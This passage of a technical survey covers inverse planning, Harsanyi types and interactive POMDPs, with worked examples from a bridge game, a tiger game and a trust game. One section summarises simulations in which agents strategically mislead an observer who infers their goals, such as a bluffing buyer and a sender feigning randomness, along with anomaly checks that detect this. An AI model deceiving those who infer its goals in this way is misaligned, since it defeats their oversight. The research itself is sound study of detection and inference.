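A sensible co-player expects the demonstrator to go if they think the demonstrator's *w* is above 11/14, so the co-player's *g* is a belief about *w*, which was already a belief about *g*. Further reasoning can't tell them who should go, because "I will go, because you will wait, because you expect me to go, because you think I expect you to wait" can continue forever without a contradiction, and so can the same chain with the roles reversed. The players need something outside the chain, such as a road sign or a local custom, to choose between the two.

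Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information*, describe the general problem as an infinite hierarchy of beliefs. Each player has beliefs about the facts of the game, beliefs about the others' beliefs about those facts, beliefs about what the others believe about that player's beliefs, and so on. In 1967 the economist John Harsanyi proposed a way to avoid writing out this hierarchy, which was to summarise everything relevant about a player, including payoffs and beliefs, in a single label called a type. Players know their own type but not the others' types.

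For the bridge, four types are enough. Mira and Theo are two, and oncoming drivers come in two kinds, A and B.

| Type | What this type believes | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| Mira | 0.9 that she faces A, who waits; 0.1 that she faces B, who goes | Go |
| Theo | 0.6 that he faces A, who waits; 0.4 that he faces B, who goes | Wait |
| A | 0.5 that they face Mira, who goes; 0.5 that they face Theo, who waits | Wait |
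| B | 0.1 that they face Mira, who goes; 0.9 that they face Theo, who waits | Go |

These four rows define an infinite hierarchy of beliefs for each driver. At the first layer, Mira assigns probability 0.9 to the other driver waiting. At the second, she assigns 0.9 to the other driver thinking that she is as likely to go as not. At the third, she assigns 0.9 to the other driver thinking her *w* is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.6. Every further layer follows from the table in the same way. *Epistemic Game Theory* (Siniscalchi, 2007) works through a similar table with two types for each player.

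A table with so few rows leaves out most of the beliefs a driver could have, but Mertens and Zamir prove that types can represent all of them if the beliefs are coherent. As Siniscalchi explains, coherence means that a player's beliefs at different layers agree where they overlap. A driver who gives probability 0.9 to the other driver waiting cannot also give 0.6 to the other driver waiting and expecting her to go, and 0.1 to the other driver waiting and expecting her to wait, because those add up to only 0.7. Each player must also be certain that the others are coherent, certain that the others are certain of this, and so on.

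With two players, the set of all types T then satisfies

T = the set of all probability distributions over S × T

where S is the set of possible facts about the game. The definition looks circular, since a type is a belief about the facts and the other player's type. Mertens and Zamir show that such a set exists by building it up one layer at a time and taking the limit.

This set is enormous even if S is finite. Mertens and Zamir also prove that a finite set of types can approximate any self-contained part of it as closely as one likes, which gives some support to the usual practice of using a short list of types. But types with nearly the same beliefs may act differently. For example, a driver with *w* = 0.78 should wait, while one with *w* = 0.79 should go.

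With types, an observer can run inverse planning as before, assigning a probability to each type instead of each goal. The observer still has to work out which types to consider and what each one believes. Harsanyi's consistency assumption helps with this. A situation is consistent if everyone's beliefs could have come from a single probability distribution, updated on each player's private information. Mira and Theo can then disagree about oncoming drivers only because they have seen different things, and an observer who knows the distribution and what each of them has seen can calculate their beliefs instead of inferring them. The assumption fails if two people simply have different hunches about strangers.

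### Agents cannot fully model each other

A type describes what an agent believes, but the agent also has to work out how to act on those beliefs. *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (Nachbar and Zame, 1996) shows that this can be impossible. In a large class of repeated games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a computer program can play some strategies to which no program can play a best response. The result does not apply to very simple strategies such as tit-for-tat. If a strategy needs only a fixed, finite memory, some best response to it also needs only a finite memory, although finding that response may take a more powerful computer.

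A best response can be impossible to compute. For example, a hypothetical co-player could have a numbered list of all computer programs that take a number as input. In round *n*, the co-player asks the demonstrator to guess whether program *n*, given the number *n*, will output 0 or 1, and starts running the program. If the program ever finishes and the guess was wrong, the co-player punishes the demonstrator.

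Suppose the demonstrator's guesses also come from a program. The list must then include another program that computes the same guesses and reverses them, perhaps at number 5,000. In round 5,000 the demonstrator's guess must be wrong, and the opposite guess would have earned more. The demonstrator can correct that guess, but the corrected strategy is a new program, and a program that reverses it is elsewhere on the list.

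Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, introduced the interactive POMDP, which adds nested beliefs to a POMDP. They explain that self-reference prevents an agent from being optimal without limit, because it would have to model the other agent's modelling of it. They compare this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem (deciding whether a given program will ever stop). They credit Ken Binmore with pointing out that an agent running on a computer may therefore choose badly when it meets other agents. Binmore's *Modeling Rational Players* (1988) had already examined what it involves to treat rational players as computing machines.

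A related difficulty is logical rather than computational. *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* (Brandenburger and Keisler, 2006) starts from a situation in which Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. This leads to a contradiction whether or not Ann believes his assumption is wrong. If she does, his assumption is true, and since she knows what she believes, she should believe that he is right. If she does not, his assumption is false, and she should believe that he is wrong.

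Brandenburger and Keisler conclude that any belief model of a certain kind has a "hole", a statement that the players can think about but cannot assume. This does not contradict Mertens and Zamir's theorem, which concerns beliefs expressed as probabilities and makes mathematical assumptions that rule out such statements. Ewerhart (1997), in *Undecidable Statements in Game Theory*, argues that players can avoid such problems if each has a private model of their opponents. A private model can be wrong and can stop at a finite depth.

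Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cite a 1993 theorem by Kalai and Lehrer as strong evidence that agents can get close to optimal play, though they leave open whether the theorem applies to their own model. In the theorem, players of a repeated game start with beliefs about each other's strategies, update them by Bayes' rule and always play a best response. If their initial beliefs do not rule out what actually happens, they eventually predict one another's moves accurately. This requirement on initial beliefs is a version of the "grain of truth" condition discussed above.

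Even when the condition holds, "eventually" can be a long time. Suppose Theo's estimate of 0.6 has the weight of ten past encounters, in six of which the other driver waited. If 80 per cent of oncoming drivers now wait, he will need about 130 more encounters before going looks like the better choice to him. An observer who watched the first hundred would see only a driver who usually waits.

### Demonstrators who teach

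So far the co-player and the observer have been different people. When they are the same person, the belief that matters to the demonstrator is what that person infers about the demonstrator's goals. A demonstrator who knows the observer is making this inference can choose actions for what they will reveal about those goals, which ordinary IRL assumes demonstrators never do.

If the two agents want the same thing, the demonstrator has a reason to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalised this in 2016 as cooperative IRL, a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function at the start. The human's best policy may differ from what they would do alone, because their actions also affect what the robot does later.

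For example, a demonstrator wants to fetch her keys from a building with three openings. Her phone is also inside. The middle opening is four steps from both items. The left opening is five steps from the keys and eight from the phone, and the right opening is eight steps from the keys and five from the phone. A robot can see which opening she takes, but not where she goes afterwards. The robot then makes the next trip and fetches whichever item it thinks she is more likely to want. Getting the right item is worth 10 to her.

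Alone, she would use the middle opening. If she does so while the robot is watching, it has to guess what she wants, so the total value to her is −4 + 0.5 × 10 = 1. If she goes left, a robot that uses a single-agent model with β = 1 will assign the keys a probability of 0.95 and fetch them, for a total of −5 + 10 = 5. The extra step is worth taking because of what the robot infers from it.

The robot in this example draws the right conclusion without knowing that she is teaching. If it also tried to infer her preferences about routes, it might decide that she likes the left-hand passage, and use that passage when it goes alone. A robot that knows she is teaching would avoid this mistake. If she takes the middle opening, that robot could also infer that she probably doesn't care much what it fetches, since the detour would have been worthwhile at any value above 2.

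People do seem to demonstrate in this way. In experiments Ho and colleagues published in 2016, participants asked to show someone else what to do took less efficient routes than participants who were just doing the task, but their routes revealed more about which outcomes were good. Psychologists call this pedagogic demonstration.

Woodward and Wood (2012), in *Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP*, propose a robot that explicitly models its teacher. It tracks its own beliefs about the task, what it thinks the teacher believes, and what it thinks the teacher believes about the robot's beliefs. They expect useful conversational behaviour to follow without anyone programming it. The robot might interrupt to say that it already understands one thing but is unsure about another, or correct the teacher if the teacher seems to have misunderstood its question. It might also look at the teacher now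 and then so that the teacher does not stop to check whether it is paying attention.

The paper is a proposal and does not test these predictions. The approach also depends on the robot being right about how people teach. Woodward and Wood note that a robot that expects a rational teacher would find a task much harder to learn if the teacher explained step one, then five, then two. Their open questions include how deeply to nest the beliefs and which model to use at the deepest level.

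### Demonstrators who mislead

If the observer will use what it learns against the demonstrator, the demonstrator has a reason to hide or misrepresent their goals. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) simulates this with a buyer and a seller. An apple and an orange are at opposite ends of a T-shaped maze. The buyer walks to one of them and eats it, and the distance walked is subtracted from the buyer's payoff. The seller sees the choice and knows the distances, but does not know how much the buyer likes each fruit. The seller then sets prices, and the buyer buys one more fruit. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

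The agents differ in how many layers of modelling they use. A level-0 agent does not model other agents' minds, a level-1 agent models a level-0 agent, and so on. The buyers are at levels 0, 2 and 4, and the sellers are at levels 1 and 3.

The level-0 buyer ignores the seller and takes whichever fruit is worth more once the walk is taken into account. The level-1 seller successfully applies ordinary IRL to this buyer. If the buyer walks eight steps for the apple, the apple must be worth at least about 8, so the seller charges just under that.

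The level-2 buyer exploits this reasoning. Suppose there is no softmax noise, the apple is one step away and the orange nine, and the buyer values the orange at 9.5 and the apple at 0.5. Taking the orange first earns 9.5 − 9 = 0.5. The seller then knows that the orange is worth at least 9 and charges 9, so the buyer gains another 0.5, for a total of 1. Taking the apple first earns 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, but the seller then thinks only that the orange is worth less than 9, so it charges 4.75, the price that maximises expected revenue. Buying the orange then gains the buyer 4.75, for a total of 4.25.

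In the simulations, the level-2 buyer always takes the apple when it is within about two steps, even if the buyer much prefers oranges. When the apple is further away, the buyer misleads the seller more subtly. At seven steps, an honest buyer would choose the apple if it were worth more than 7, but the level-2 buyer chooses it only if it is worth more than about 7.5. The seller then underestimates how much the buyer likes apples and sells them too cheaply.

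The level-3 seller expects these tricks. A level-2 buyer takes an apple that is one step away whichever fruit it prefers, so the seller learns nothing from that choice and keeps the two prices equal. As the apple gets further away and bluffing requires a longer walk, the seller starts to raise the apple's price, but by less than the distance alone would justify. If the buyer takes an apple that is further away than the orange, the seller treats this as very strong evidence that the buyer prefers apples, because a bluffing buyer would have taken the orange.

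Against this seller, the level-4 buyer is "essentially cornered". It can deceive the seller only in small ways, mostly when the fruits are about equally far away, and otherwise has to behave much like the level-2 buyer. Alon and colleagues suggest that the benefits of deeper reasoning level off, at least in games like this one.

These agents deceive and distrust each other because they have conflicting interests and model each other's minds. Each one maximises its own reward and has no built-in preference for deception or distrust. An agent can use the same methods to hinder someone while appearing to help. The study had no human participants, so it does not show how far real buyers and sellers behave like this.

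The level-3 seller can also be too suspicious, because it always assumes that it faces a level-2 buyer and so misreads an honest one. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (2024) studies this error in simulated agents. Overly cautious agents come to believe that an honest partner is trying to trick them, and lose rewards as a result. An observer therefore needs the right depth of reasoning to read the demonstrator correctly, since reasoning too deeply can also cause errors.

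### Noticing deception without understanding it

An observer who models other agents' reasoning only to a certain depth cannot represent a deceiver who reasons more deeply. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) ask in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* whether such an observer can at least notice that something is wrong and reduce the deceiver's gains.

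The main test is an ultimatum game with 12 rounds. In each round, a sender offers the receiver a share of one unit of money, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as proposed. Otherwise, both get nothing. The level-1 receiver considers only level-0 senders. Some of these make random offers. The others want to keep as much as they can, but will offer more after a refusal, up to a limit. The receiver does best against the second kind by refusing low offers until they improve. Refusing a random sender doesn't improve its later offers, so the receiver should accept whatever it offers.

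A level-2 sender therefore pretends to be random. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which a greedy level-0 sender would be very unlikely to make, and then cuts its offers sharply. Updating by Bayes' rule doesn't correct the receiver's mistake, because a random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers with probability 1/11, so a long run of tiny offers is exactly as likely as any other sequence of the same length. The receiver remains convinced that the sender is random, and the sender keeps 40 to 70 per cent more than the receiver expects.

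The receiver also runs two checks. The first tests whether the offers look typical of the supposed sender by compressing the sequence of offers with gzip, a standard file-compression program, and comparing the result with simulated sequences. Random offers compress poorly, whereas the same low offer repeated many times compresses very well. The second tests whether the receiver's total earnings are within the range it should expect from that sender. If every kind of sender the receiver can model fails these checks, the receiver stops relying on its beliefs and refuses all further offers.

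Refusing every offer hurts the receiver too, but it works as a threat. The level-2 sender can simulate the receiver, so it foresees the refusals and makes more varied and generous offers to avoid them. With one choice of settings, the checks reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40 per cent. The sender still pretends to be random, but has in effect learned to do so more carefully.

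The researchers found a similar effect in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss. A level-2 player who could normally fool a level-1 opponent lost 2 points a round to a level-3 opponent who saw through the bluff. With the checks, the level-2 player noticed the unexpected behaviour and switched to the safest strategy, and both players then earned nothing.

Strict settings for the checks cause the receiver to mistake a truly random sender for a fraud and refuse money it should have taken. Against one of the deceptive senders, some settings cut the receiver's earnings by more than half compared with having no checks. No combination of settings was best against every sender. An unexpectedly generous partner can also set off the alarm, as can an honest one whose behaviour the receiver has modelled badly. From the alarm, the receiver learns only that its hypotheses are wrong, not what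 the sender wants.

Such checks can show an observer inferring goals that all the hypotheses fit poorly. Bayes' rule cannot show this because it only compares hypotheses with each other, and one can come out far ahead even if all of them are poor. But the checks can detect an error only if it produces a poor fit, so they would not help the observer at the bridge, whose mistaken crash costs of 3 and 24 predict Mira's and Theo's behaviour perfectly.

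## Interactive POMDPs

A demonstrator who plans around a co-player's beliefs has to update their estimate of those beliefs during the interaction. For example, Theo's opinion of oncoming drivers should shift a little each time one waits for him. An interactive POMDP (I-POMDP) is a POMDP whose hidden state includes a model of the co-player, so the demonstrator can use Bayes' rule to learn about the co-player as they would about any other hidden part of the state.

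Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi developed interactive POMDPs because an ordinary POMDP can represent another agent only in its transition function. The modeller has to average over the co-player's possible actions, as in the effective transition function T_eff, and treat them as noise. This noise makes old observations less useful, because the co-player may have changed the situation since. The transition function is also usually static, so the agent never gets better at predicting the co-player, however long they interact.

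### What the hidden state contains

The demonstrator in an I-POMDP is uncertain about an interactive state (*s*, *m*₂), which combines the physical state *s* with a model *m*₂ of the co-player. A model is any computable rule that maps the co-player's observations so far to probabilities for their next action.

Subintentional models predict the co-player's actions without attributing beliefs or goals to it. The simplest makes every action equally likely. In fictitious play, the demonstrator assumes that the co-player draws actions from a fixed but unknown distribution, and estimates it by counting the co-player's past actions. A finite-state controller is more powerful. It has a small number of internal states, an action for each, and a rule for moving between them. Tit-for-tat, for example, is a finite-state controller with two states.

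An intentional model describes the co-player as a rational agent with beliefs and preferences. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call this model a type, in Harsanyi's sense, and divide it into a belief and a frame. The frame contains everything else that determines the co-player's best action: the available actions, the possible observations, the transition, observation and reward functions, and the rule for adding up rewards over time. Mira and Theo have the same frame but different beliefs. The division is useful because the belief changes with every observation while the frame stays fixed.

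The demonstrator needs a probability distribution over the co-player's possible beliefs, because an average belief can hide differences that affect what the co-player does next. *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Moreno, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. One player has to find out which of two doors hides a tiger. Each time this player listens, there is a 50 per cent chance of a growl that reveals which one. A second player, further away, can hear whether the tiger growls but not where. With or without a growl, the second player expects the first, on average, to assign a probability of 0.5 to the tiger being behind the left door. But after a growl the first player knows where the tiger is and will open a door, while after silence they are still at 0.5 and will listen again.

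Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that no agent can directly change or observe another agent's model. When Theo sounds his horn, he changes the physical world, and the other driver's belief changes only if they hear it. Any headphones the other driver wore would be part of the physical state, so the framework can also represent actions that affect what another agent can notice. These assumptions let the transition function keep its usual form, T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), which does not include the agents' models.

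The reward function may depend on the co-player's model as well as on the physical state. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi expect that usually only the physical state will matter, but their definition allows for a demonstrator who wants another agent to hold a particular belief.

### The belief update

After acting and observing something, the demonstrator updates their belief in four steps:

1. Predict the co-player's action from each model the demonstrator considers possible. For an intentional model, this means solving the co-player's own planning problem.
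2. Use the transition function to predict the new physical state, given both actions.
3. Predict what the co-player will observe in that state, and update the belief inside the model as the co-player would.
4. Weight each resulting interactive state by the probability of what the demonstrator actually observed, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

In symbols,

b′(s′, m₂′) ∝ Σ_s,m₂ b(s, m₂) Σ_a₂ P(a₂ | m₂) T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) O₁(o₁ | s′, a₁, a₂) Σ_o₂ O₂(o₂ | s′, a₁, a₂) τ(m₂′ | m₂, a₂, o₂)

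O₁ and O₂ give the probabilities of each agent's observations, and τ is 1 if the co-player's model would change from m₂ to m₂′ after that action and observation, and 0 otherwise. Without the co-player terms, this is the ordinary POMDP update. The demonstrator does not need to see the co-player's action, because the update sums over every action a₂ the co-player might have taken.

The original framework assigns equal probability P(a₂ | m₂) to each of the co-player's best actions and zero to all others. Researchers who fit the model to people generally replace this rule with a softmax.

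### Stopping the regress

If the co-player's belief is itself about the demonstrator's beliefs, step 3 contains another four-step update, and so on. Finitely nested I-POMDPs stop this recursion by building the beliefs from the bottom up. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2009) calls them the computable counterparts of I-POMDPs in general.

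A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical state and treats other agents' actions as noise, so it is an ordinary POMDP agent. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the physical state and about which level-0 or subintentional model describes the co-player. At level *k*, the set of interactive states is

IS_k = S × M_k−1, with IS_0 = S

where M_k−1 contains all the models up to level k − 1. To predict a co-player, a level-2 demonstrator solves level-1 models, each of which requires solving level-0 models. The cost of this grows quickly with the level.

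Interactive POMDPs keep several useful properties of POMDPs. The demonstrator's current belief, now over interactive states, summarises everything relevant in their history. Value iteration, the standard method of calculating values by working back one step at a time, converges to a unique answer, and its error shrinks by at least a factor of γ at each step. With rewards no larger than 100 and γ = 0.9, 88 steps bring the error below 0.1.

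The value function, which gives the value of each belief, also stays piecewise linear and convex, meaning that its graph is the upper edge of a set of straight lines. Each line gives the expected value of following one plan as the belief varies, and the agent picks the plan with the highest value at its current belief. A program can therefore store a list of plans instead of a value for each of infinitely many beliefs.

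### The tiger game

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the framework with a two-player version of a standard POMDP problem. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. On each turn, each agent listens, opens the left door or opens the right door. An agent gets 10 for opening the prize's door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening. If either agent opens a door, the tiger's position for the next turn is random. The agents don't affect each other's payoffs directly, but by opening a door, one agent can make the other's information about the tiger's position worthless.

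An agent that listens hears a growl, which comes from the correct side 85 per cent of the time. It also hears a creak from the left, a creak from the right, or silence. This second signal correctly indicates what the other agent just did 90 per cent of the time, and each of the two wrong signals occurs 5 per cent of the time.

Suppose the demonstrator is at level 1 and the co-player at level 0. Neither knows where the tiger is, and the demonstrator knows that the co-player gives each door a probability of 0.5. The demonstrator listens. In step 1 of the update, they work out that a co-player this unsure will listen too. In step 2, nobody has opened a door, so the tiger stays where it is. In step 3, the co-player hears a growl from the left or the right, and their probability for the left door becomes 0.85 or 0.15. In step 4, the demonstrator hears a growl from the left and no creak.

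| Tiger's position | Co-player's probability for left | After step 3 | After step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

The demonstrator now assigns a probability of 0.85 to the tiger being behind the left door, and 0.745 to the co-player also thinking it is more likely there. The growl is evidence about the co-player's belief as well as the tiger's location, because both players were listening to the same tiger.

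If the same thing happens again and one turn remains, the demonstrator can predict that the co-player will open the right door with probability 0.70, open the left with probability 0.04, and otherwise listen. No fixed noise model could produce this prediction, because the prediction depends on what the demonstrator has just heard.

### What the extra modelling gains

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the level-1 demonstrator with one who uses a fixed noise model, in which the co-player opens each door with probability 0.1 and listens with probability 0.8. These probabilities come from the game's payoffs. On the last turn, opening a door that hides the tiger with probability *p* is worth 10 − 110*p*, and listening is worth −1, so an agent should open a door only if *p* is below 0.1. If the demonstrator considers every possible belief of the co-player equally likely, the co-player opens the left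 door under a tenth of those beliefs, opens the right door under another tenth, and listens under the rest.

With one turn left, the level-1 model offers no benefit because the co-player's move cannot change the demonstrator's immediate payoff, and there is no later turn in which the tiger's new position could matter.

With two turns left, the gain comes from knowing how many turns the co-player has left. A level-0 agent with two turns left has more reason to listen, because another growl can guide its last turn. It should open a door only if *p* is below about 0.045. The level-1 demonstrator therefore expects the co-player to listen with probability 0.91, while the noise model still uses 0.8 and so overestimates the chance that the tiger will move.

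Suppose the demonstrator thinks the tiger is behind the left door with probability 0.2 and adds up rewards without discounting. The best plan is to listen, then open the left door if the growl comes from the right. This plan's expected total reward is 1.1 under the noise model. Under the level-1 model it is about 1.9, even if the demonstrator ignores creaks. Someone playing alone could expect 2.5. The plan is the same under both models, so here the level-1 demonstrator forecasts their earnings better but does not earn more.

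At a probability of 0.04, the two models lead to different choices. Under the noise model, opening the left door immediately is worth 4.6 and listening first is worth 4.2, so its user opens the door. Under the level-1 model, listening first is worth 5.4 because the co-player is unlikely to disturb the tiger, so its user listens. An observer who assumed that the level-1 user had used the noise model would need another explanation for the listening. If the observer knew everything but the penalty for meeting the tiger, they would conclude that it was at least 122, when it is really 100.

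With three turns left, the demonstrator can track how the co-player's beliefs change. Suppose the demonstrator doesn't initially know what the co-player believes, then hears a growl from the left and no creak. The silence suggests that the co-player didn't open a door, as they probably would have if they had been nearly certain. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi calculate that, with two turns to go, the co-player will open the left door with probability 0.009, listen with probability 0.966, and open the right door with probability 0.025. The right door is more likely than the left because the co-player probably heard the growl from the left too. The noise model still gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for these actions.

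A level-1 demonstrator can also use creaks. A creak means that the co-player has probably opened a door and the tiger may have moved. A demonstrator who was fairly sure of the tiger's position can then discard that belief, expect the co-player to listen for the next two turns, and open a door after two matching growls, even if the growls contradict the original belief.

### Inferring reward, belief and level together

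An observer can run an I-POMDP backwards in the same way as an MDP. Each hypothesis now has at least three parts: a reward function R, a starting belief b_start and a level *k*. For each combination, the observer works out what the demonstrator would have believed at each step and how likely they would have been to act as they did:

P(R, b_start, k | actions) ∝ P(R, b_start, k) × Π_t π_k(a_t | b_t, R)

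The belief b_t comes from applying the update to b_start and everything the demonstrator has observed up to time *t*. If the observer did not hear the same growls as the demonstrator, they also have to average over what the demonstrator might have heard. In an I-POMDP, the demonstrator's level is part of their planning method, and *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind* (2019) states that inferring a reward function is ill-posed unless the observer takes that method into account.

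The three parts can be confused because different combinations lead to the same action. Suppose a demonstrator with two turns left listens instead of opening the left door. Any of these three would do so:

| Level | Penalty for the tiger | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Value of opening | Value of listening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.04 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| 0 | 130 | 0.04 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
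| 0 | 100 | 0.05 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The observer can't tell from this choice whether the demonstrator is reasoning about the co-player, is more afraid of the tiger, or is slightly less sure where it is. Repeating the same situation would not help much, since a demonstrator of any of the three kinds would usually make the same choice again.

Observing the demonstrator in different situations can separate the effects of its level, starting belief and rewards. A creak changes what a level-1 demonstrator does next but doesn't affect a level-0 demonstrator, whose model contains no other agent who could open a door. When the demonstrator opens a door, the tiger's position becomes random, so the starting belief no longer matters and later choices reflect only the level and the rewards. An observer who can arrange such events will learn more than one who waits for more data.

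In *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange*, Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015) tested how well this kind of inference works on simulated players whose real settings they knew. The players played a ten-round trust game, in which an investor sends money that triples in value and a trustee decides how much to return. For each player, the researchers searched for the combination of level, guilt and planning horizon that made the observed moves most likely. Guilt is the part of the reward function that measures how much a player dislikes ending up with more than their partner. The planning horizon is how many rounds ahead the player looks.

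The method recovered guilt very reliably, but slightly overestimated the trustees' levels. It made its worst errors with far-sighted investors whose trustees planned only two rounds ahead. Looking further ahead gains an investor nothing against such an impulsive partner, so the method often classified the investor as short-sighted too. Hula and colleagues add that a real investor might actually stop planning so far ahead with such a partner, in which case the estimate would be correct. The choice of partner therefore affects what an observer can learn about a player.

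Some levels cannot be told apart even with unlimited data. Hula and colleagues prove that in games like this one, a level-2 investor behaves exactly like a level-1 investor. A level-1 trustee moves second and believes that nothing they do will change how the investor behaves, so they gain nothing from planning ahead and act like a level-0 trustee. A level-2 investor, who models a level-1 trustee, therefore makes the same predictions and choices as a level-1 investor, who models a level-0 trustee. By the same argument, a level-3 trustee behaves like a level-2 trustee.

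An earlier study of the trust game did not account for this and misclassified nearly all the level-2 trustees with low guilt as level 3. Hula and colleagues suspect that small numerical errors determined the classification. An observer should therefore check which levels lead to different behaviour in a particular game before estimating anyone's level.

### Learning a co-player's model from behaviour

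The trust-game method chose among a few values of each setting. Han and Gmytrasiewicz (2018), in *Learning Others' Intentional Models in Multi-Agent Settings Using Interactive POMDPs*, tried to infer almost everything about another agent at once. In their version of the tiger game, one player observed the other, a level-0 demonstrator. The observer knew the possible actions and observations, and knew that the demonstrator discounted future rewards, but had to infer eight numbers: the demonstrator's starting belief, two numbers for the transition function, two for the observation function, and the rewards for listening, finding the prize and meeting the tiger.

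The method starts with 2,000 random guesses, each a complete set of eight numbers. On each turn, the program solves the planning problem for each guess and predicts what a demonstrator with those numbers would do and hear. It gives more weight to guesses that fit the observer's own observations. It then draws a new set of guesses in proportion to these weights and varies them slightly. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's earlier version, the interactive particle filter, did this only for beliefs and assumed that the observer already knew the frame.

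In the main test, the demonstrator waited for three growls in a row from the same side and then opened the other door. After 50 turns, the average guess was close to the truth:

| | True value | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability for the left door | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| Hearing accuracy | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Reward for listening | −1 | −0.95 |
| Reward for meeting the tiger | −100 | −99.23 |
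| Reward for the prize | 10 | 10.09 |

The learned models also predicted the demonstrator's actions better than fictitious play or a model with equal probabilities.

The close match for the rewards is surprising, because behaviour alone cannot determine them. This demonstrator always takes the best action, so it would make the same choices if the true rewards were all multiplied by 1.5, giving −1.5, −150 and 15, or all increased by 5, giving 4, −95 and 15. The observer's prior allowed any reward between −200 and 200, so it included both alternatives. The match must therefore come partly from the prior or the sampling method. The accurate predictions are more convincing evidence that the method works, because they don't depend on choosing between equivalent reward functions.

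Simple behaviour reveals even less. In another test, the demonstrator received a reward of 10 for listening, the same as for the prize, and so listened on every turn. Han and Gmytrasiewicz point out that more models can produce a simpler policy, which makes the inferred values less definite. A demonstrator who always listens might value listening highly, have a strong fear of tigers, or hear too poorly to ever be sure enough to open a door.

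In a second version of the paper, presented at NeurIPS, Han and Gmytrasiewicz also inferred the other agent's level. The NeurIPS reviewers (2018) disagreed about how much this achieved. One noted that the method needed 1,000 to 2,000 samples even for very small problems. This reviewer expected the number to grow astronomically for larger problems and suggested that subintentional models might be a better choice there. Another asked how the observer could learn a reward function without seeing any rewards, and accepted the reply that each sampled model includes a reward function.

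Panella and Gmytrasiewicz (2017), in *Interactive POMDPs with Finite-State Models of Other Agents*, used a subintentional model. Their agent earns more reward by learning a finite-state controller that reproduces the other agent's behaviour. It can also use the controller to learn about the physical world from the other agent's actions, as someone might infer rain from a neighbour's umbrella. When two such agents learned about each other at the same time, they came to coordinate their actions in one test environment. But a finite-state controller contains no reward function, so an observer can use it to predict what a demonstrator will do, though not to find out what they want.

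Neural networks offer another approach. Han and Gmytrasiewicz's *IPOMDP-Net* (2019) builds the structure of an I-POMDP into a network that learns the transition, observation and reward functions by trial and error. This network outperformed one without that structure and generalized better to larger environments not seen in training. Moreno and colleagues trained agents to predict one another's beliefs, and those that modelled more layers of belief performed better. During training, however, each agent could look back at everything the others had observed, a record that an observer inferring a person's goals rarely has.

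### Objections

Every prediction in a finitely nested I-POMDP depends on the level-0 model, and critics can fairly call the choice of model arbitrary. The choice matters in the tiger game. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's level-0 agent expects the other player to listen 80 per cent of the time, while Han and Gmytrasiewicz's expects each of the three actions equally often. After two growls in a row from the left, the first agent is 95 per cent sure that the tiger is there, but the second is only 90 per cent sure because it thinks the tiger is more likely to have moved between growls. An observer who starts from the wrong level-0 model will misjudge how much evidence the demonstrator has, and therefore how cautious the demonstrator is.

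The observer can infer the level-0 model along with the other unknowns. Han and Gmytrasiewicz's observer in effect did this, because one of the eight numbers it had to infer was the probability that the tiger stays in place when the demonstrator listens. That probability is 0.67 if the other player chooses among the three actions at random, and the observer's average estimate was 0.69. But each additional unknown gives the observer another way to explain the same behaviour.

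The observer's hypotheses may also omit the true model and so fail the "grain of truth" condition. Bayes' rule can never raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero. A level-*k* agent always has this problem with a co-player at its own level or above, as the deceptive buyers and senders showed. The Alignment Forum post *fixed points in mortal population games* argues that real agents cannot meet the condition because of self-reference and limits on computation.

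Subintentional models are a partial answer. If no intentional model fits a co-player, the demonstrator can still learn a finite-state controller that predicts the co-player's actions, and can respond sensibly without understanding the reasons for them. This is less useful to an observer, who is trying to find out what someone wants. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also considered spreading the prior over a very wide range of models, giving simpler ones more probability. A wider prior is less likely to exclude the true model, but it leaves more models to evaluate.

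A third concern is that I-POMDP agents may never reach an equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own policy. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Achieving Equilibrium in Interactive POMDPs*, prove that the agents approach a weaker kind, called a subjective equilibrium, if their initial beliefs are compatible with what actually happens. Each agent then responds as well as possible to its own beliefs, and nothing it observes contradicts them, but they can still be wrong about situations that never arise. For example, a demonstrator who always waits at the bridge might wrongly believe that oncoming drivers would never give way, and never find out. Battigalli and Bordoli (2022), in *Strong Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium*, note that such beliefs may even conflict with what everyone knows about the game, because agents need not consider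 whether their beliefs make sense given the others' goals.

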